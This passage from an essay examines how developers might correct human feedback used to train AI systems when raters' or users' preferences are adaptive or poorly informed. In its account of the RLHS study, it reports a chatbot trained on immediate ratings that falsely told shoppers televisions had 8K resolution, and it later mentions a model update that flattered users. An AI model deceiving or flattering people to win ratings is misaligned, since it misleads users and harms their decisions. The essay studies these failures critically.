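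The simplest way to apply this to feedback is to give people the facts before they rate. A data worker who has never seen a doctor could read a short list of what a nurse should check in a feverish child before rating the chatbot's advice. If her rating falls, she probably lacked information. An AI system could also try to estimate what a user would want if she knew more or thought harder, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a partial solution.

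More information won't change the preference of a tenant who knows exactly what damp does to the lungs and still doesn't want a dry flat. Her preference may not be spurious either, even if she talked herself into it as the fox talks himself into disliking grapes. Harsanyi assumes that people who deceive themselves either have a different preference underneath or no longer know what they prefer, but a tenant who has simply stopped wanting a dry flat may have no other preference underneath.

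Harsanyi's treatment of addiction has the same limit. If an addict has considered the facts and seriously wants to stop, as she might show by seeking medical help, he counts that as her real preference. If she concludes after equally careful thought that she is better off continuing, he accepts that too. By this test, someone who pays for a time limit on her phone really wants to use it less. But the test would also count a smoker as really wanting to smoke if her chatbot had removed her wish to quit without telling her anything false.

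### Discarding suspect choices

Developers can also keep people's choices as they are and discard those made under suspect conditions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, apply their rule for when one option is clearly better than another to the choices that remain:

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

The rule covers choices made under different "ancillary conditions", which are features of the choice that may affect what she picks but that a planner would not count as part of what she gets. Examples are the time of day, the order of a menu, or which option is the default. We can recognise such a condition by asking whether it would change if someone else chose for her. Being tired at the moment of choice passes this test because another chooser might not be tired, while a car's colour fails it because the colour is the same whoever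 picks the car.

Suppose a user decides at noon that she would rather sleep that night than watch another hour of videos, but at midnight she watches the videos.

| Choices that count | What the rule implies |
|---|---|
| Noon and midnight | Neither option is clearly better |
| Noon only | Sleep is better |
| Midnight only | The videos are better |

Some people would trust her choice at noon because she was not yet tempted, while others would trust her choice at midnight because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that her choices alone cannot settle this. They allow researchers to discard choices, which they call pruning, but want explicit and preferably objective reasons, for example that the presentation confused or manipulated her.

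If she picks something from a set of options under any condition that remains after the pruning, the rule never ranks anything else in that set as clearly better for her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property makes finer distinctions. They also prove that the rule's rankings never form a cycle, however erratic her choices are.

This respect for choice makes the rule poor at correcting for adaptation. To discard the tenant's refusal of a dry flat, an official would first have to decide that her years in the damp had distorted it. If she grew up in damp housing and has always refused to leave it, the rule cannot rank the dry flat higher even after pruning, because she has never chosen it.

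### Rating the advice after its consequences

People may rate advice highly because it has given them false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking people for ratings after they know how things turned out. In their main test, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. For example, she may need a television with 8K resolution. After training on ratings collected at the end of the conversation, one chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

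Waiting for real consequences is slow, and bad advice can hurt people in the meantime, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. A language model played a shopper, decided whether to buy, learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, and only then rated the chatbot's service. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot influence the errors.

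They then recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots. Buyers gave one rating before and another after they learned whether the product had the feature they needed.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
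| Average benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one.

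This is good evidence that delaying the rating can remove the reward for false promises, at least when the consequences are simple and quick to check. But the researchers told each participant which feature to look for and measured benefit by whether they got it, so the study doesn't test whether people want the right things. If a real shopper had stopped wanting a decent television because she thought she would never afford one, a chatbot trained on delayed ratings would help her find a poor one.

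Feedback given in hindsight also depends on the preferences the person has by then. If a recommender turns Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories, he will give it an excellent rating. The developer could instead use a simulated judge with Bob's original preferences, but relying on initial preferences would mean never nudging Diana to exercise.

### Adding surveys to engagement

Surveys can help a company distinguish time users enjoyed watching videos from time they regret. The company asks a sample of users whether a video was worth their time, trains a model to predict how other users would answer, and combines the prediction with expected viewing time. The following numbers are made up.

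| | Expected viewing | Users who say it was worth it | Viewing that was worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political clip | 10 minutes | 30% | 3 minutes |
| Lesson on fixing a tap | 6 minutes | 80% | 4.8 minutes |

A ranking by viewing time puts the clip first, but the combined ranking puts the lesson first. The survey corrects for weak self-control as long as people answer honestly. It would not reveal the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on TikTok, because a student may sincerely say that each video is worth her time and still wish that nobody used the platform. The company would have to ask her about that wish separately.

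When a preference is adaptive, weighting watch time by predicted survey answers can make things worse. The man who stopped wanting company would say that nearly every video was worth his time. If he watches a ten-minute video and the model predicts a 90% chance of a favourable answer, the video scores nine minutes, and the company takes this as confirmation that the app should keep filling his evenings. A company that tracks survey results over several years could also mistake scale adaptation for progress, if users come to call a video "worth it" whenever it isn't terrible.

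### Choosing and weighting the raters

A developer can leave out raters with low standards or give their ratings less weight. In the earlier made-up example, raters compared a thorough medical answer with a polite but careless one. The 20 raters used to good care chose the thorough answer 80% of the time, but the 80 who judged by courtesy chose it only 40% of the time, so the careless answer narrowly won.

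Suppose the developer counts each rating from the 20 raters four times. The thorough answer's share becomes

(4 × 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4) / (4 × 20 + 80) = 96/160 = 60%.

The thorough answer now wins, but the result is less precise. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 100 raters weighted this way provide as much information as 64 weighted equally. The more serious drawback is that a rater who has never had good care now has a quarter of the influence of one who has.

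The developer can't set these weights without already knowing whose standard is better. Income is a crude guide, since a majority in Roder-DeWan and colleagues' survey approved of the careless nurse. Whose standard is better also depends on the question, and the 80 may know better which advice a family without a clinic could follow. Filtering by consistency doesn't help either, because raters may apply an adapted standard very consistently.

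Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the opposite approach, giving more weight to the people an AI system could harm most. If most raters are insensitive to a form of discrimination, counting everyone equally will produce a system that is insensitive to it too. The people who face the discrimination often know more about the harm, and a developer might even let the person with the strongest objection decide. This is sound if those raters still recognise when they are being wronged. But if they have come to see mistreatment as normal, as Vasanti apparently did with her husband's beatings, giving them more weight could bring the wrong standard into the data.

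### Equivalent income

Economists have a correction designed for people whose reported satisfaction depends on what they expect. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, describes a measure called equivalent income. We choose reference conditions, such as good health and a dry home, and ask what income under those conditions would be exactly as good for a person, by her own preferences, as her actual life. In symbols, equivalent income M solves

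u(M, reference conditions) = u(actual income, actual conditions).

It follows that

M = actual income − what she would pay to have the reference conditions.

Suppose the tenant who marks homes out of ten has $1,000 a month left after rent, and every extra $100 would raise any of her marks by one point. The dry flat costs the same rent as the damp one.

| | On moving in | Later, if only her scale has shifted | Later, if her ranking has changed |
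|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for the damp flat, where she lives | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mark for the dry flat | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| What she would pay each month for the dry flat | $400 | $400 | −$100 |
| Equivalent income, with a dry flat as the reference | $600 | $600 | $1,100 |

When she moves in, she rates the dry flat four points higher than her own, so she would give up $400 a month for it. If a shift in her scale then raises both ratings by three points, the gap stays at four. Her satisfaction doubles, but her equivalent income is still $600, which is right if neither her housing nor her ranking of homes has changed.

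Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, defend the principle that if two people agree about which of their lives is better, the one who has that life is better off, however satisfied each reports being. A contented peasant and a miserable millionaire may both prefer the millionaire's life. If they do, we should not take from the peasant to compensate the millionaire for being miserable.

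If the tenant's ranking has changed, the measure goes badly wrong. She would need an extra $100 a month to find the dry flat as good as the damp one, so her equivalent income is $1,100. Suppose her neighbour has a dry flat, prefers it, and has $1,050 left after rent. The neighbour has more money and a healthier home, yet is worse off than the tenant by this measure. Fleurbaey lists this among the standard objections to equivalent income, since it can happen whenever people's preferences differ. The result is acceptable if the tenant has unusual tastes, but much less so if she has adapted to the damp.

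The result also depends on the reference conditions. Decancq and colleagues suggest choosing conditions under which we would be willing to compare people by income alone. Normal health is a good candidate, because nearly everyone wants it. Other things, such as hours of work, have no equally obvious normal level. Critics also object that two people with the same preferences in the same situation get the same equivalent income even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable, which a hedonist will find hard to accept.

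Researchers can calculate the measure by asking people what they would pay, or estimate it from satisfaction surveys, as Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq did in *What good is happiness?* with Russian household data. They use the survey answers to learn how people rank different aspects of life, and disregard the reported level of satisfaction.

Equivalent income would do little for comparisons of chatbot answers, which record only rankings. It would be more useful for judging how data workers are doing. If a worker earns $320 a month and would give up $60 of it never to see violent material again, her equivalent income is $260. It stays at $260 if she later rates her job more highly only because she expects less of jobs. A poorer worker who can spare only $10 to avoid the material would have less deducted, but her equivalent income would still be low because her income is low.

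### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not treat preferences as the target. They ask what a system should do when a person's preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. More information may not change such preferences, and they are in no sense more rational than the ones they replaced. Serving the person's current preferences risks shifting them further. Serving a mix of her past, present and future preferences requires weights that nobody knows how to set.

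Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its social role. They point out that data workers already do something like this, since a worker who marks which answer is more helpful is applying a standard and need not want either answer for herself. For a general assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know exactly what a person values, helps her make informed choices without pretending that hard ones are easy, and leaves room for her values to grow without manipulating them. A good assistant also refuses to help her hurt other people.

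Suppose the tenant asks a housing assistant to renew her lease. An assistant that only satisfied preferences would renew it, and one that corrected them might try to talk her out of it. A good assistant could mention that her cough may be due to the damp, show her two dry flats at a similar rent, and renew the lease if she still wants to stay. It can do this even when nobody can tell whether her preference has adapted, which is a large advantage.

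The difficulty then becomes who sets the standards. When the people affected can't really negotiate them, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use standards that people would agree to under fair conditions. But even in a real negotiation, someone who has learned to expect little may ask for little. Data workers who had never worked under a better standard might accept one that let their employer show them violent material without warning. A theory of fair agreement could exclude that standard on the grounds that the workers could reasonably reject it, but the theory would then rely on a view of what people are entitled to, much as Nussbaum's list does.

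### The case against correcting

Someone who thinks developers should leave feedback alone could argue as follows.

1. To correct a person's feedback is to put the developer's view of what is good for her in place of her own.
2. Developers would mainly correct the feedback of people who already have the least say.
3. A proper correction requires knowing what a person would prefer if nothing distorted her judgement, and often there is no such preference.
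4. So developers should use feedback as people give it.

The first premise's charge of paternalism is fair against some corrections. If a developer gives a poor rater's answers a quarter of the usual weight, he has overruled her. But a developer who tells her what a nurse should check, or asks her again after she has seen the results, still relies on her own answer. Even overruling a rater seems harmless when her answer can be checked against the facts. If she marks a dangerous dose as correct, the developer has no duty to her to train a chatbot on that mistake.

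The second premise raises a serious worry, because people readily dismiss disabled people's testimony as adaptive. A company that looked for low standards only among its poorest raters would repeat the error Marsh warns against, since well-paid people adapt too and may, for example, put up with being on call all night. But leaving feedback uncorrected can also silence people. When most raters don't notice an insult, a simple majority outvotes the few who do. The premise therefore supports applying the same tests to everyone and being slow to discount anybody's complaints, but it doesn't support a rule against all correction.

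The third premise comes from Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach assumes each of us contains a perfectly rational agent with settled preferences, trapped in a shell of human psychology. They see no reason to believe in such an agent.

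Their main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has complete information and attention, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit does for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front, and Joe has no true preference for a correction to recover.

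This objection is strong against anyone who, like Harsanyi, looks for a person's true preferences "at a deeper level". It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who leave conflicting choices unranked and make no claims about what lies behind them. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent if we ask only whether a person's attitudes fit together. On that view, someone who sets a limit on her scrolling and then ignores it has conflicting attitudes, and we can say so without imagining a second person inside her. But the adapted tenant's attitudes may fit together, so this approach may give no grounds for correcting them.

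Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because we can safely assume that people prefer to pay less. The shopper who ends up with the wrong television is in a similar position. The tenant who likes her damp flat is closer to Joe, except that a doctor can measure the damage damp does, and can therefore say that the flat is bad for her lungs without any theory about what she would want if she were perfectly rational.

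The third premise also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, his choice of cake on Monday doesn't show one. A developer who trains on that choice is deferring more to whoever arranged the counter than to Joe.

### Leaving the data alone

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, point out that a cafeteria director has to put something at the front, so she influences what people eat whatever she does. Developers are in the same position because they have to choose whom to hire, whether the form allows a tie, how the instructions define "helpful" and how much weight a click gets relative to a complaint. A company that recruits four fifths of its raters from places with poor healthcare gives their standard four times the weight of the other raters', even if it never adjusts a rating.

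This reply shows that uncorrected data is not neutral, but not that developers should arrange things according to their own idea of users' welfare. The director could rotate the dishes, or ask her customers how they would like the counter arranged. Someone who distrusts developers' judgement can reasonably want simple, public rules that developers can't easily bend to their own interests.

### Asking again after offering something better

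Developers can sometimes change what people have before asking what they prefer. Khader similarly recommends that aid workers change people's circumstances with them before trying to change their minds. A video company might let users spend a month with their current feed and a month with one that stops after each video, and then let them choose. If half the users try the feeds in the opposite order, the results can also show whether people simply prefer whichever feed they used last.

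| | Choose the calmer feed after trying it last | Choose the calmer feed after trying it first |
|---|---|---|
| Most people have come to prefer the calmer feed | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Most people prefer whatever they had last | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

In the first case, the company has good reason to think that its old engagement data did not accurately reflect what users want when they know both feeds. In the second, the users resemble Elster's labourers, who prefer the town or the countryside depending on where they live, and we can't infer from their choices which feed is better for them. A company that tried only one order could not tell these cases apart.

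Asking people again after their circumstances change respects their answers more than any other correction, because the final answer is theirs. It is also the hardest to carry out. A company can change a feed for a month, but it can't easily give its raters a clinic or its lonely users friends. A month may also be too short to undo an adaptation that took ten years. If someone still prefers the old feed after a fair trial, the company should count this as evidence for the old feed, although it doesn't prove that the person hasn't adapted.

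### Who decides on the correction

Users could make some of these decisions themselves. One might tell an app at noon to ignore what she clicks on after midnight. That would settle which of her choices to discard, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule cannot do, and it is hard to call it paternalism if she can change her mind at noon the next day. Someone with an adapted preference would have no reason to use the setting, so it mainly helps people who already know that something is wrong.

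Groups can decide too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems, and some of their rules differed from the developers'. Li concludes that affected groups should help identify the values a system follows, but warns that this makes people responsible for working out and communicating their values, which is easier for groups with strong organisations. A data workers' association that can pay someone to attend meetings will have more influence than freelancers who have never met.

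Those who correct ratings can also easily consult the wrong people. Raters should have a say in how a company treats their work, but users bear the consequences of bad medical advice. A mother without access to a clinic has a stronger claim than the rater or the developer to decide what counts as good advice about fever. Users' decisions will not perfectly reflect their welfare, because groups may conform and people may approve of standards that hold them back. But letting users decide gives them a way to object, which a correction made inside the company does not.

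### What developers say they aim for

The standards that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models are closer to a description of a role than to a rule for satisfying preferences. The companies wrote these standards themselves, so the standards do not meet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' demand for negotiation among everyone affected.

Anthropic published its constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company writes there that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that it does not want Claude to be like media built to maximise engagement. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they get value from it, not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want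 to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec now has five values, including human agency and care, and is founded on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and it treats people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of that. A year earlier, it had added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

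These standards help in cases like that of the man who no longer wants company. He would endorse his reliance on a chatbot if asked to reflect on it, so his reliance would pass Anthropic's test of reflection. But the guidance about other support applies even if he doesn't want any. A chatbot that followed it might mention the local choir, then keep talking to him if he wasn't interested.

These documents describe how models should behave, not how a company should weigh clicks or ratings in training, and the two can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec already said that models should not be sycophantic when the company released its flattering update in April 2025, but thumbs-up data had helped train the model to flatter people.
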